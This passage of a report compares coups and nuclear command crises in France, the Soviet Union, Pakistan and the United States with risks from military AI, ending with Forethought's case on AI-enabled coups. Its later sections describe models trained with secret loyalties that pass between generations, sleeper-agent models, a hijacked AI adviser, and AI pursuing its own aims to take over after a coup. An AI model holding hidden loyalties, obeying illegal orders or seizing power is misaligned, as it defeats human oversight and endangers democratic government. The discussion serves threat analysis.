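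Thiry detonated it at 6:05 a.m. on April 25, in bad weather. The yield was about a kiloton or less, far below what the scientists had expected. The generals in Algiers had given up about four hours earlier.

De Gaulle's motive is harder to establish. Donald Brennan, an American strategist, wrote in 1968 that France had set off the device to keep it from the rebels. Brian Jenkins, an expert on terrorism, later concluded from talks with French officials that this story was a myth. He returned to it in a short book, which OODA Loop's *When Armies Divide* describes. Tertrais has good evidence that the coup changed the date of the test, but thinks de Gaulle mainly wanted to show who was in charge. If de Gaulle had only wanted to destroy the device, he could have ordered an immediate explosion without regard for the scientific results. The people at Reggan seem to have been more concerned than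 de Gaulle that the device might be captured.

The rebels could not have used the device as a weapon without a lot of engineering work, because the mechanism that assembled it was built into the test tower. Nothing suggests that they planned the coup around it, and two of the four generals had opposed the nuclear programme. The dispute over Algeria caused the mutiny, and the device was at most an opportunity that arose later.

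Transistor radios did more to defeat them. On April 23, de Gaulle broadcast an appeal to the nation, and many conscripts in Algeria heard it on their radios. Commanders find it harder to control what their soldiers know when the president can talk to them directly. But an AI system that could convincingly imitate the president's voice might weaken that protection.

### The Soviet coup of August 1991

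The Soviet coup put officers much closer to usable nuclear weapons. On August 18, 1991, a group that included the defence minister, the KGB chairman and the vice-president isolated Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. They wanted to stop a treaty that would have given the Soviet republics more power. At about 4:30 p.m. they cut his communications, including the link to his Cheget, the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch.

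Nikolai Sokov explains in Sokolski and Tertrais that the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each had a Cheget too. Soviet designers had wanted the country to be able to retaliate even if its leader was dead, so when the president's Cheget stayed silent for long enough, the other two gained more powers. Making Gorbachev unreachable had the same effect as killing him. The plotters could then raise the alert level and, if the warning system reported an attack, order a launch. Sokov does not know whether they could have launched first.

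It is also unclear what the plotters did with this power. Sokov reports that they put nuclear forces on higher alert for several hours on August 19. His evidence includes a submarine commander's account and an anonymous airman's story that crews near Khabarovsk loaded nuclear weapons onto aircraft. But Tertrais, in the same book, writes that the chiefs of the three strategic services cut the plotters off from the nuclear command system, and that the rocket forces' commander visibly lowered the alert level of mobile missiles. American intelligence reportedly noticed nothing unusual. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though they might describe different forces at different hours.

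Soviet Foreign Minister Alexander Bessmertnykh said that the missiles had remained under the control of "the competent bodies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms* (1991). This revealed little, since the defence minister was one of the plotters. Senator Sam Nunn raised the subject with Gorbachev in Moscow on September 2 and was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021). Valentin Stepankov, the Russian prosecutor who investigated the coup, concluded that the briefcase hardly mattered because the top generals and the KGB controlled the weapons, The Moscow Times reported.

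The plotters lost even though no one took their weapons away. The Moscow Times' *On This Day in 1991 a Coup Was Attempted in Moscow* recounts that their attack on the Russian parliament on the night of August 20, 1991, stopped after three young men died in a clash at the barricades, largely because too many commanders refused to take part. Soldiers and elite KGB units also refused to fire on demonstrators, according to *The August Coup* from 17 Moments in Soviet History.

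Some of these men were clearly unwilling to kill civilians, but others took longer to decide. Nearly all the senior commanders had carried out the plotters' first orders. The commander in Leningrad announced the state of emergency on television and became neutral only when the coup was failing. Singh argues that officers wait to see which side will win, and that explains this behaviour better than principle does.

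The collapse of Soviet authority caused the coup, and would probably have done so without nuclear weapons. But the command system made it easy for the plotters to take over nuclear control, because they needed only three officials to cooperate. Afterwards the government took the leader's bodyguards and communications away from the KGB and gave them to separate agencies. Designers of automated forces would face the same problem if they let officers take over whenever the president could not be reached, because a plotter could then gain command simply by cutting the president's communications.

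The breakup of the Soviet Union also showed that possessing nuclear warheads can be useful even without the codes to arm them. In May 1992, the staff of two nuclear storage units at air bases in Ukraine swore allegiance to the new Ukrainian state. Ukraine then physically held some warheads, and although it could not arm them, they gave it bargaining power with Moscow and Washington. Civilians could similarly keep the keys to an encrypted AI model, but the keys would no longer prevent officers from using the model once they had a decrypted copy.

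### Pakistan's nuclear command

Pakistan's military has controlled the country's nuclear weapons for decades. The army first seized power in 1958, long before Pakistan had a weapons programme. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto started one in the 1970s and kept the generals out of its decisions, but General Zia-ul-Haq overthrew him in 1977 and took charge of the programme.

Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who worked in Pakistan's nuclear administration, describes the later transfers in Sokolski and Tertrais. After Zia died in a plane crash in 1988, the army chief, Mirza Aslam Beg, could have declared martial law but let the constitutional successor take office. Bhutto's daughter Benazir then became prime minister. She said she was never fully informed about the weapons, but Beg told Khan that scientists had briefed her completely. In 1989 she accepted a CIA briefing on Pakistan's nuclear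 programme, after which the president and Beg trusted her even less. In 1993 the outgoing civilian president, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, chose to give the army custody of the programme's secret papers because he did not trust the interim government.

Pakistan's parliament approved the military-dominated system in 2010, with the prime minister as its formal head. A 2025 constitutional amendment strengthened the army's position. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) reports that the army chief, Asim Munir, gained full command of the division that manages the nuclear stockpile. South Asian Voices reports that a new four-star army general will manage the nuclear forces, and the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, reports that this general will answer to the army's chain of command. The Wire, an Indian outlet, concludes that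 all nuclear authority now rests with Munir. That may be true in practice, but the other accounts mainly describe who manages the weapons, not who may order their use.

In Pakistan and France, nuclear weapons strengthened whichever side was already stronger, the army or the civilian leadership. Pakistan's army was powerful before it had nuclear weapons, but they gave it another reason to stay powerful and a subject it could keep from elected leaders. Tertrais observes that in France they instead helped establish the president's authority over the generals.

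The Pakistani case also shows that secrecy can weaken the control of the people guarding a programme. A. Q. Khan, the scientist who ran the uranium programme, built a network that sold nuclear technology abroad. Feroz Khan blames weak oversight and authority divided among the president, the prime minister and the army chief. How much individual generals knew is still in dispute.

### Commanders who kept weapons out of the conflict

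These crises can also support a more hopeful view, because nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of them. Thiry did not give his device to the rebels. By Tertrais's account, senior Soviet commanders cut off their own defence minister. Nobody seized China's nuclear base during the power struggles of 1967. Optimists about nuclear proliferation argue that people who handle such dangerous weapons become careful, and that professional habits can survive political chaos.

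That is a fair reading of the outcomes, but some were close calls. Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, in Sokolski and Tertrais, point out that the fate of the French device depended on Thiry, who seriously considered the rebels' request. Sagan has compared such cases to a flight on which a wing cracks and the engines fail. The passengers are glad to survive but do not praise the aircraft. Four of the nine states that had built nuclear weapons by 2013 had gone through political crises that affected their control of those weapons. The people involved also have reasons to exaggerate their caution.

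Some of the military's restraint depended on officers disobeying orders. If the Soviet service chiefs did block the defence minister, they protected the constitution by defying him. A system in which commanders could not refuse orders would have helped the plotters.

Nuclear weapons are also of little use in a struggle for power at home. The French generals could not have governed Algiers with a nuclear bomb, and the Soviet plotters needed men to clear a crowd from around a building. A capable AI system could help rebels by tracking opponents, directing drones and running captured ministries. Commanders who left nuclear weapons alone gave up little, so their restraint is weak evidence of how they would treat an AI system that could help them win.

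## How American armed services treated civilian decisions on new weapons

The American record shows how officers behave in ordinary times when they disagree with civilians about who should hold a powerful new weapon. It includes no case like that of Jean Thiry, the general in the Sahara who had to decide whether to keep a nuclear device for mutineers. American officers lobbied, leaked and stalled, but almost never refused an order. Within about 20 years, civilians had still given them nearly everything they had asked for on nuclear custody.

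### The Army's bomb and the civilian commission

The Army ran the Manhattan Project under civilian supervision. General Leslie Groves reported to a small committee led by Vannevar Bush, a civilian engineer, and ultimately to Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the president. But civilian supervision of the bomb's use was light. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* explains that Groves wrote the strike order of July 25, 1945, and Stimson approved it. Truman gave no written approval, and Groves later called Truman's decision "one of noninterference". The order told the air forces to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready, so they needed no new permission to bomb Nagasaki. The day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more bombs be dropped without his express authority, and the Army complied.

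The Army then tried to keep a large role in atomic energy in peacetime. It helped draft the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The bill would have allowed serving officers to sit on a part-time atomic energy commission and run it day to day. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) adds that people who broke the bill's secrecy rules would have faced up to a decade in prison.

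Truman supported the bill at first. Groves, Bush and the chemist James Conant defended its sweeping powers before Congress, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. But many of the project's scientists objected to continued military control of their research, and Truman withdrew his support. In August 1946 he signed Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill, which gave the bombs to an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) of five full-time civilians. Groves had opposed civilian custody, as Atomic Archive notes, but the Army handed over the stockpile within months.

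The officers had lobbied openly, lost and obeyed, which is how civilian control is supposed to work. They still had some influence, because the new law put an officer in charge of the AEC's weapons division and a military committee advised the commission. More importantly, the president could transfer bombs to the armed forces whenever he thought national defence required it, and they spent the next two decades asking presidents to do so.

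### How civilians gave up custody

At first, the United States had few atomic bombs to hand over. In April 1947 Truman was shocked to learn that the country had about 13, none of them assembled, according to the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) wrote this formerly top-secret account of the argument over custody from 1945 to 1977.

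The armed forces wanted custody of the atomic bombs. Norris Bradbury, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. General Kenneth Nichols, who succeeded Groves as head of the military's atomic organisation, answered that men could not rely on a weapon they had never handled. In a memorandum he drafted in 1948, he also warned that giving a function "two masters" invites confusion. The Pentagon made a similar argument in 2026, when it refused to let Anthropic keep a say over how the military used Claude.

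On July 21, 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the two sides in the dispute over custody of the atomic bomb took it to Truman. Most of those who argued the military's case were civilians, including Defense Secretary James Forrestal and Army Secretary Kenneth Royall. *Meeting at the White House* (1948), a record of the discussion, lists among their main reasons that whoever would have to deliver the bomb should have custody of it.

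AEC chairman David Lilienthal described the 15-minute meeting in his notes, *Meeting with the President* (1948). He told Truman that the technical arguments mattered less than broad policy, which the president had to judge as the country's chief magistrate and not only as its commander. Royall complained that spending 98 per cent of atomic energy money on weapons made no sense if the country wasn't going to use them. Lilienthal thought this could hardly have reassured a president worried about trusting the military with the bomb.

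Royall had also suggested that the Joint Chiefs might authorise atomic attacks themselves, according to CrimeReads. The law gave civilians custody of the bombs, but there was no official policy on when to use them. Civilian custody therefore had the practical benefit of preventing the military from using the bombs on its own authority.

Truman refused the request. Three days later he declared that custody of atomic weapons belonged to "the civil authorities" (Truman Library, 1948). Forrestal came away believing that Truman might reconsider after the November election, so principle may not have been the only reason he refused when he did.

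The services obeyed the decision but prepared for its reversal. Their chiefs ordered the military's atomic organisation to train enough people to take over the stockpile if the president ever agreed. By 1950 one storage site had 11 AEC employees and about 500 military personnel, who inspected and maintained the weapons under the AEC's supervision. Bradbury's technical objection had lasted about two years. At least one commissioner came to think civilian custody was "an empty concept".

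The Korean War changed Truman's mind. In the summer of 1950 he let the military store bombs without their nuclear cores in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier. Crews could insert the cores of these early bombs separately, so the AEC was able to keep the cores in the United States. On April 6, 1951, Truman approved the transfer of a small number of cores to the Air Force for storage on Guam. Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, found out about the request indirectly, and when he arrived at the White House, he learned that Truman had already decided.

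Five days later Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur, the most famous American general. He was willing to let the military hold atomic bombs that same week, which suggests that he did not think his authority depended mainly on civilian custody of them.

Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, transferred far more weapons to the military. But in 1955 he kept those with yields above 600 kilotons, about 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, in AEC custody even when they were at military bases. Keeping civilian custodians on warships proved impractical, so from 1956 the AEC appointed as its custodians the commanding officers of ships and bomber bases, the same officers whom civilian custody was meant to restrain.

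In 1959 Eisenhower gave the Pentagon custody of every nuclear weapon it had deployed, about 82 per cent of the stockpile. By 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission held only about 1,800 finished weapons, all at military sites. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving them up, which would cut 36 posts and save $293,000 a year. Lyndon Johnson agreed in February 1967.

The main reason for the change was speed. Missiles had to be ready to launch within minutes, so crews could not wait for a civilian to bring a core, and newer weapons had the core sealed inside. No general had to seize a weapon, because presidents signed custody over to the military in a series of lawful transfers that each seemed sensible at the time.

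### Delegation under Eisenhower

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Feaver describes two ways for civilians to manage nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, civilians hold the weapons or the means of using them, which makes unauthorised use less likely. Under delegative control, they set general rules and leave the rest to officers, which makes the weapons more likely to work after a surprise attack. According to War on the Rocks, governments have moved back and forth between the two. Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* adds that a state may change its arrangements during a crisis, so peacetime rules can be a poor guide to what would happen in a war.

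No American president is known to have delegated more authority over nuclear weapons than Eisenhower did when he approved their use in advance. He first let commanders use them to defend American airspace, then signed a broader authorisation on May 22, 1957. Burr (2001), who edited the declassified instructions for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, writes that a few top commanders could use nuclear weapons if an attack had begun and they had no time or means to reach the president. The attack did not have to be nuclear, so the commander in Europe could have used them against a massive conventional assault that threatened to destroy major American forces. The permission lasted only until a commander could contact the president or his successor.

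Eisenhower gave officers this power willingly, but he spent more than two years tightening the wording of the instructions and planned to let only six or seven commanders read them. He said in 1958 that giving the authority to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out". The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* contains one of the safeguards, an order to warn bomber crews that commanders might recall them before they reached their targets.

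The secrecy was a serious drawback because Congress and the public could not question a policy they didn't know about. The first documents proving the policy existed came out only in 1998, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). That year, unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some predelegation still existed.

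According to The New York Sun, Eisenhower overruled some of his commanders in the summer of 1958. He told them that a communist blockade of the Taiwan Strait would not justify a nuclear attack on China.

### Curtis LeMay's alleged policy

In 1957 Robert Sprague, an industrialist on a presidential panel studying the threat of Soviet attack, worried that Soviet bombers might destroy American nuclear bombers on the ground. General Curtis LeMay, who had built the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, Strategic Air Command (SAC), reportedly told him that American reconnaissance planes would see the Soviets preparing, and that he would destroy their bombers before they took off. When Sprague objected that this was not national policy, LeMay reportedly replied that it was his own policy.

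The journalist Fred Kaplan told this story in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), relying on Sprague's memory of a conversation a quarter-century earlier. LeMay never acted on the alleged plan. He may have meant it or been showing off to a nervous visitor.

The story is more worrying because the custody arrangements made LeMay's plan physically possible. SAC's base commanders were then the AEC's custodians for the largest bombs, which had no coded locks. A general determined to strike first would have had to persuade his subordinates, but would not have needed any civilian's help.

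### Locks and the row of zeros

Permissive action links, or coded locks on nuclear weapons, were an attempt to restore some civilian control without moving the weapons back. The immediate problem was in Europe, where by 1960 American nuclear bombs sat on or near aircraft that belonged to allied countries. American law required the United States to keep possession of the bombs, and members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy doubted that it was doing so. Representative Chet Holifield was willing to accept that an American guarding an armed plane on the ground had custody of its bomb, but he said this was plainly no longer true once the plane took off.

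The committee's members toured the European bases that winter, and their concerns helped persuade John F. Kennedy to order locks in June 1962. O'Donnell writes that Kennedy's memorandum covered every American nuclear weapon, but the memorandum's title refers only to weapons in NATO. Ballistic missile submarines had no locks that needed an outside code until the 1990s, partly because the Navy feared that a submarine might lose contact with its commanders just when it had to fire.

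The Air Force's silo-based Minuteman missiles in the United States had a related device. Two officers had to enter an eight-digit code to enable their missiles before they could launch them by turning keys. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s, claimed that until 1977 this code was 00000000 and every crew knew it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the Air Force told Congress a code of all zeros had never enabled a Minuteman.

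Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. Under the 1973 edition, the code switches would "under normal conditions" be set to eight zeros. That alone proves little, because an ordinary combination lock can also rest at zero when its code is something else. But in the wartime checklist, the crew only had to turn a switch to "enable", with no step for entering a different code. The 1978 edition added that step. According to an official SAC history, SAC made the change so that one officer could sleep while the other stayed on duty. It removed the code from the launch centres and arranged for higher command to send it with a launch order.

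The SAC history strongly supports Blair's account, because it says the change eliminated the launch centre's "independent launch capability". Even if the digits were not all zeros, the crews had the code, so the device could not stop a crew willing to launch without authority. Other obstacles remained, including the need for two officers to act together.

It's less clear that Strategic Air Command (SAC) disobeyed anyone. Blair argued that its commanders cared more about a fast launch than about preventing an unauthorised one. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who had wanted the locks, told Blair decades later that he was shocked. But Kennedy's order concerned Europe, and nobody has published an instruction that barred SAC from keeping the code in the launch centres. If McNamara believed the missiles were locked, SAC had carried out his policy in a way that defeated its purpose, and he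 had failed to check. Today the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

### Two attempts to restrain a president

All these controls protect a president's authority from officers. In 1974 and 2021 senior officials worried instead about the president.

In August 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly asked the military to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. Newspapers published the story that month, citing Pentagon officials. No written record of the request is known, and Nixon gave no order that would have put it to use.

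In January 2021, two days after the attack on the Capitol, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gathered the officers who ran the Pentagon's command centre. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa report in *Peril* (2021) that he reviewed the nuclear launch procedure with them, said he had to be part of it, and had each of them confirm that they understood. He had also telephoned his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not about to attack.

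Milley told the Senate that September that he was not in the chain of command and had not tried to put himself there. He said that his job under the rules was to make sure the president was fully informed, and that the defense secretary's staff had known about the calls to China. By his account, he only reminded his subordinates of the correct procedure. But an officer at the command centre could easily have understood him to mean that no launch should go ahead without his agreement, although the chairman advises the president and has no legal power to veto an order.

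Schlesinger and Milley both acted irregularly by informally putting themselves between a president and the armed forces. Schlesinger had the better claim because he was a Senate-confirmed civilian and the normal chain of command ran through his office. Milley's defenders can argue that the danger was urgent and that he blocked nothing. But a chairman who can reassure the country by quietly stepping in can also do so when the president is right.

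Milley's case also shows how heavily punishment depends on who holds office. Joe Biden kept him as chairman until his term ended in 2023 and pardoned him in January 2025. Days later, Hegseth withdrew Milley's security detail and ordered a review of his conduct.

### Who brings new weapons into the armed forces

The services badly wanted the weapon in the custody dispute, but civilians also have to consider that a service may neglect a technology because it threatens established careers. Two political scientists disagree about how armed forces overcome such neglect.

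Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that large military organisations resist change and that civilians have to force it on them, usually when the civilians fear a war. Since civilians lack expertise, they rely on military mavericks. His best example is Britain before the Second World War. Most Royal Air Force leaders favoured bombers, but in 1937 ministers insisted on putting more money into fighters, and Hugh Dowding, the difficult officer who led Fighter Command, knew how to use them.

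Stephen Rosen argued in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that mavericks rarely change an armed service, because other officers do not trust them. In his account, respected senior officers develop a new idea of how to win and then create a career path for younger officers who practise it. It takes a generation for enough of those younger officers to reach the top. Admiral William Moffett, for instance, helped make naval aviation a route to high command between the world wars. Civilians can protect such officers but can't easily replace them. Rosen also thought that officers had laid much of the groundwork for Britain's air defences before ministers stepped in.

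The two theories predict different kinds of resistance. If Posen is right, a service may stall until a minister insists. If Rosen is right, the minister's order may change the budget but not the promotion system, and the new weapon will suffer once the minister leaves.

### The admirals' revolt of 1949

The Revolt of the Admirals was a fight between the Navy and the Air Force over who would deliver atomic bombs. In April 1949 Defense Secretary Louis Johnson cancelled the *United States*, a giant aircraft carrier designed for nuclear bombers, five days after workers had laid its keel. He had not consulted the navy secretary, who resigned. Meanwhile, the Air Force was buying the B-36, a long-range bomber.

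Naval officers and their allies fought back by almost every means short of disobeying an order. A civilian aide in the Navy Department wrote an anonymous document alleging corruption in the B-36 contract. The House Armed Services Committee investigated the allegation and found it baseless. Captain John Crommelin leaked senior admirals' confidential letters to the press. In October, several admirals told Congress that the B-36 was a poor aircraft. Some also condemned the mass bombing of cities as immoral, an awkward argument for the Navy to make because its own planned carrier for nuclear bombers had just been cancelled.

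Truman removed Admiral Louis Denfeld, the chief of naval operations, soon after he testified. The House committee called this a reprisal. The admirals had a fair point, since Johnson had decided hastily and Congress was entitled to their honest opinion, but the anonymous smear and the leaks are harder to defend.

Defense Secretary Louis Johnson's victory over the Navy in 1949 was short-lived. The president let a carrier take partly assembled atomic bombs to the Mediterranean in September 1950, and Congress soon funded a new class of large carriers. Arthur Radford, a leader of the admirals' revolt, became chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 1953. The Korean War helped the Navy more than the revolt had, because military budgets grew and carriers proved useful.

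### Bombers, missiles and drones

The Air Force adopted long-range missiles more slowly than it had adopted bombers. To save money, it cancelled its first intercontinental missile programme in 1947, and it gave such missiles a low priority for years afterwards. Edmund Beard, in *Developing the ICBM* (1976), blames this on the bomber pilots who ran the service, who found it hard to imagine a strategic force without pilots.

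There were also good technical reasons to wait. Early atomic warheads were too heavy for a practical rocket, and planners wanted a missile to land within about 1,500 feet of its target after crossing an ocean. The much more powerful hydrogen bomb changed this, because a light warhead could destroy a city even if it missed by two or three miles.

Trevor Gardner, a civilian assistant to the Air Force secretary, was the first to see the opportunity in intercontinental ballistic missiles. He set up a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann, which recommended a crash programme in February 1954. The Air Force gave the job to General Bernard Schriever, who built a new organisation outside the normal bureaucracy. Eisenhower made the programme a top national priority in 1955, and the first missiles went on alert in 1959. Gardner's role fits Posen's theory that civilian intervention drives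 military innovation. Schriever's role suggests that a civilian sponsor still needed a capable officer with authority, which is closer to Rosen's emphasis on senior officers.

Robert Gates, defense secretary from 2006 to 2011, faced a similar problem with drones. Troops in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted many more of them to watch roads and follow insurgents. In a speech to Air Force officers in April 2008, Gates said that getting more surveillance to the wars had been "like pulling teeth". He recalled that in 1992, when he was director of the CIA, the Air Force would not split the cost of a pilotless aircraft with the agency.

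Air Force leaders replied that they were already expanding as fast as they could train crews, and that drones that survived over Iraq would not last long against an enemy with modern air defences. The second point was reasonable, but soldiers were dying in the wars the country was actually fighting. Gates set up a task force that bypassed the usual procedures. That June he also dismissed the Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff, officially because the service had mishandled nuclear weapons. By 2011 the Air Force was flying about 50 round-the-clock drone patrols, up from about a dozen in 2007.

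The delay over drones is a better example of shirking than the delay over missiles, because the technology already worked and Defense Secretary Robert Gates had said what he wanted. Gates prevailed because he checked progress himself and could fire people. But it took two wars and his persistence to end the delay, and drone crews long complained of poor promotion prospects, as Rosen's theory predicts.

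### Trust in AI today

The armed services show little sign of resisting AI as the Air Force once resisted drones. Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026) reports that David Wolfe, the Air Force's senior enlisted leader, began assembling an "AI Action Team" in December 2025, the month before Hegseth told the whole department to become "AI-first". The team grew from about 30 people to about 100. About 500 sailors had taken an introductory AI class by May. Service leaders were eager to move faster but wary of trusting the technology completely.

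The experiment with promotions could matter more than the classes. The Air Force is using AI to prepare material for promotion boards, though people still choose the officers. The Army has gone further by using it to screen out weak candidates. If Rosen is right that careers determine which technologies survive, whoever sets the software's criteria will have some influence over what kind of officer gets promoted. Civilians who want to control the military's use of AI should therefore pay attention to personnel systems as well as weapons.

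Former officials and suppliers are pushing the military to trust AI more in combat. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary until 2025, said that once AI decides "who to kill" better than a person does, the military should let it (Military Times, *‘Let the AI do it’*, 2026). He added that the service must first be confident of this, and should test the system and train its operators intensively. Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which sells counter-drone weapons, told a conference in September that people should begin inside the decision process and eventually move outside it (Barrett, *‘It’s not science fiction’*, 2026). Drone swarms can leave a crew only seconds to react.

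These speakers have a product or a policy to promote, so their views don't show how far ordinary pilots and gunners trust AI. War on the Rocks gives a more practical reason for caution. An autonomous aircraft might save a pilot by distracting an enemy or collide with a friendly plane. Operators have no reason to trust it unless the Air Force explains which unexpected behaviour is acceptable and who is responsible for it. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, likewise expects that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with AI agents.

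A pilot who switches off an unreliable system is using professional judgement rather than defying civilian control. Switching off a system is shirking if civilians ordered its use after proper tests and the pilot simply dislikes it. Hegseth's decision to let a board waive testing rules makes the two cases harder to tell apart, because an officer who hesitates over an untested system may well be right.

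### Why software is harder to hold back

American officers mostly resisted in quiet or lawful ways. They lobbied Congress, leaked letters, gave an unwelcome weapon a low priority and, if Blair is right, left the lock on the Minuteman missiles open. No service is known to have refused a president's direct order about nuclear weapons. Civilians usually won when they paid close attention, as Gates did with drones. They fared worst over the Minuteman codes, apparently because nobody outside SAC checked the panel. The admirals protested openly and lost their chief, but they got most of what they wanted because of the next war.

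Civilian custody would be even harder to maintain for AI than it was for nuclear bombs. An official in 1947 could count the country's bombs from memory, and an inspector would have noticed if one were missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspection that finds nothing missing is little evidence that no one has copied them.

The closest AI equivalent to the old compromise of storing a bomb in one place and its core in another is to let the armed forces hold a model while civilians control the computers it needs. That could work for training, which takes enormous data centres. It would work much less well for running a finished model, because that needs far fewer chips and the armed forces already own many for other purposes.

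A president can reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons because it almost never arises. Armed forces use AI all day, for maintenance and translation as well as targeting, so civilians can't approve each use and must grant most permissions in advance. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* describes the same difficulty with digital attacks, which leaders may have to authorise without knowing exactly when or how officers will carry them out. Eisenhower could personally edit instructions meant for six or seven commanders, but a president can't do that for every analyst and drone crew with access to a model.

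Civilians have one advantage that the AEC lacked, because armed forces will keep needing new AI models. Military technicians learned to look after atomic bombs within a few years and then barely needed the commission. Whoever supplies AI models keeps some influence, though less in a sudden crisis, when a model a few months old may be good enough.

Software can also have locks, including better ones than were available in the 1960s. A system could require fresh authorisation for particular actions. War on the Rocks reports that in June 2026 Trump's national security memorandum ordered a new version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, to ensure that they "respect the chain of command". The Minuteman dispute suggests that such a rule could fail if the unit that operates the weapon also holds the credentials that unlock it. The lock would not restrain that unit, and civilians would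 find out only if they sent someone to check.

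## The case that the greater danger is a leader with an automated force

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that one person might use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They reason that all rulers, even dictators, have depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate, and that advanced AI could end that dependence. They worry more about the leaders who give the orders than about officers who might use a weapon without permission, which is the danger that nuclear locks and custody rules guard against.

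The argument concerns AI that beats the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers. In April 2025 Davidson and his colleagues wrote that this was far beyond existing systems, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought it might arrive within five or ten years. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson's work puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10 per cent over the next 30 years. Past coups can neither confirm nor refute this estimate, because no AI-enabled coup has ever happened.

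### Three ways AI could replace supporters

An AI workforce has singular loyalty if it obeys one person rather than an institution or the law. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because military AI would attract a lot of scrutiny. But a head of state already has a legitimate claim to command the armed forces, and could insist on robots that follow his orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival hurriedly deploys a system trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles which comes first, so the system obeys some illegal orders.

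Military AI today follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. If a government removed the operators and changed nothing else, the AI would still obey, but nobody would check whether the orders were lawful. A force loyal only to its leader could therefore arise by accident, before anyone had considered a coup.

The same oversight could help a commander. A general normally works through colonels and captains, any of whom might refuse, but could give orders to an automated brigade directly. A chief executive similarly relies on engineers. If AI replaces them and follows every lawful instruction, nobody is left to object when a lawful instruction is unethical.

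An AI system can also be secretly loyal to one person, and company heads are best placed to arrange this because their companies train the models. Once AI does most of a lab's research, a chief executive could have it build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, and armed forces could eventually buy and deploy models that have it. A president or a general would need help from inside a lab, which would be easier to get if the government ran it.

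Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide an aim until a particular cue appears. They have also detected some of these models with simple tests of their internal activity, but nobody knows whether such tests would work on a model trained to evade them.

Exclusive access means a few people can use much stronger AI than anyone else. A head of state could restrict the best models on national security grounds, then use them to plan election campaigns, watch opponents and find gaps in the constitution. In Forethought's example of a military coup, a few officers with access to the best hacking tools take over an AI adviser that most of the armed forces consult. They use it to tell everyone that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Coup plotters have used radio stations for the same purpose, but officers might find a trusted adviser more convincing.

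A company head with exclusive access might develop new technology so quickly that the company came to dominate industry, and then use its factories to make weapons. This seems the least likely of Forethought's scenarios, because the government would have to overlook or tolerate a huge industrial build-up until it was too late to intervene.

In any of these cases, the leader might not keep power. Davidson and his colleagues point out that a plotter could unknowingly rely on AI with its own aims, which would help with the coup and later take over.

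### When a plot needs fewer people

A colonel with 10 units to gain from a successful coup and 40 to lose from a failed one joins only if more than 80 per cent sure of success. Suppose the coup needs n other officers, and the colonel thinks each of them has a 0.9 chance of joining, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them join is

0.9ⁿ

If each officer independently has a 0.9 chance of going through with a plot, the chance that all of them do is about 0.35 with ten other officers and 0.81 with two, so the colonel stays out of the larger plot but joins the smaller one. Real officers don't decide independently, because each watches what the others do, but a smaller plot still has fewer people who might back out or report it.

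If the leader needs no officers, only the leader's own threshold for acting matters. If the prize were large enough that the leader would accept a 20 per cent chance of success, full automation would let the leader act even though the colonel would refuse those odds.

Partial automation might instead make it harder to recruit accomplices for a coup, until the leader no longer needed them. Forethought notes that a new ruler could use AI to replace even close allies, so an accomplice who foresaw this would have little reason to believe a promise of promotion. If the promise is worth only 2 units to the colonel instead of 10, the threshold rises from 80 per cent to about 95 per cent.

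### Beijing and Leipzig in 1989

Forethought's argument assumes that human refusal has been an important check on leaders. The best-known refusal of 1989 failed to stop a massacre.

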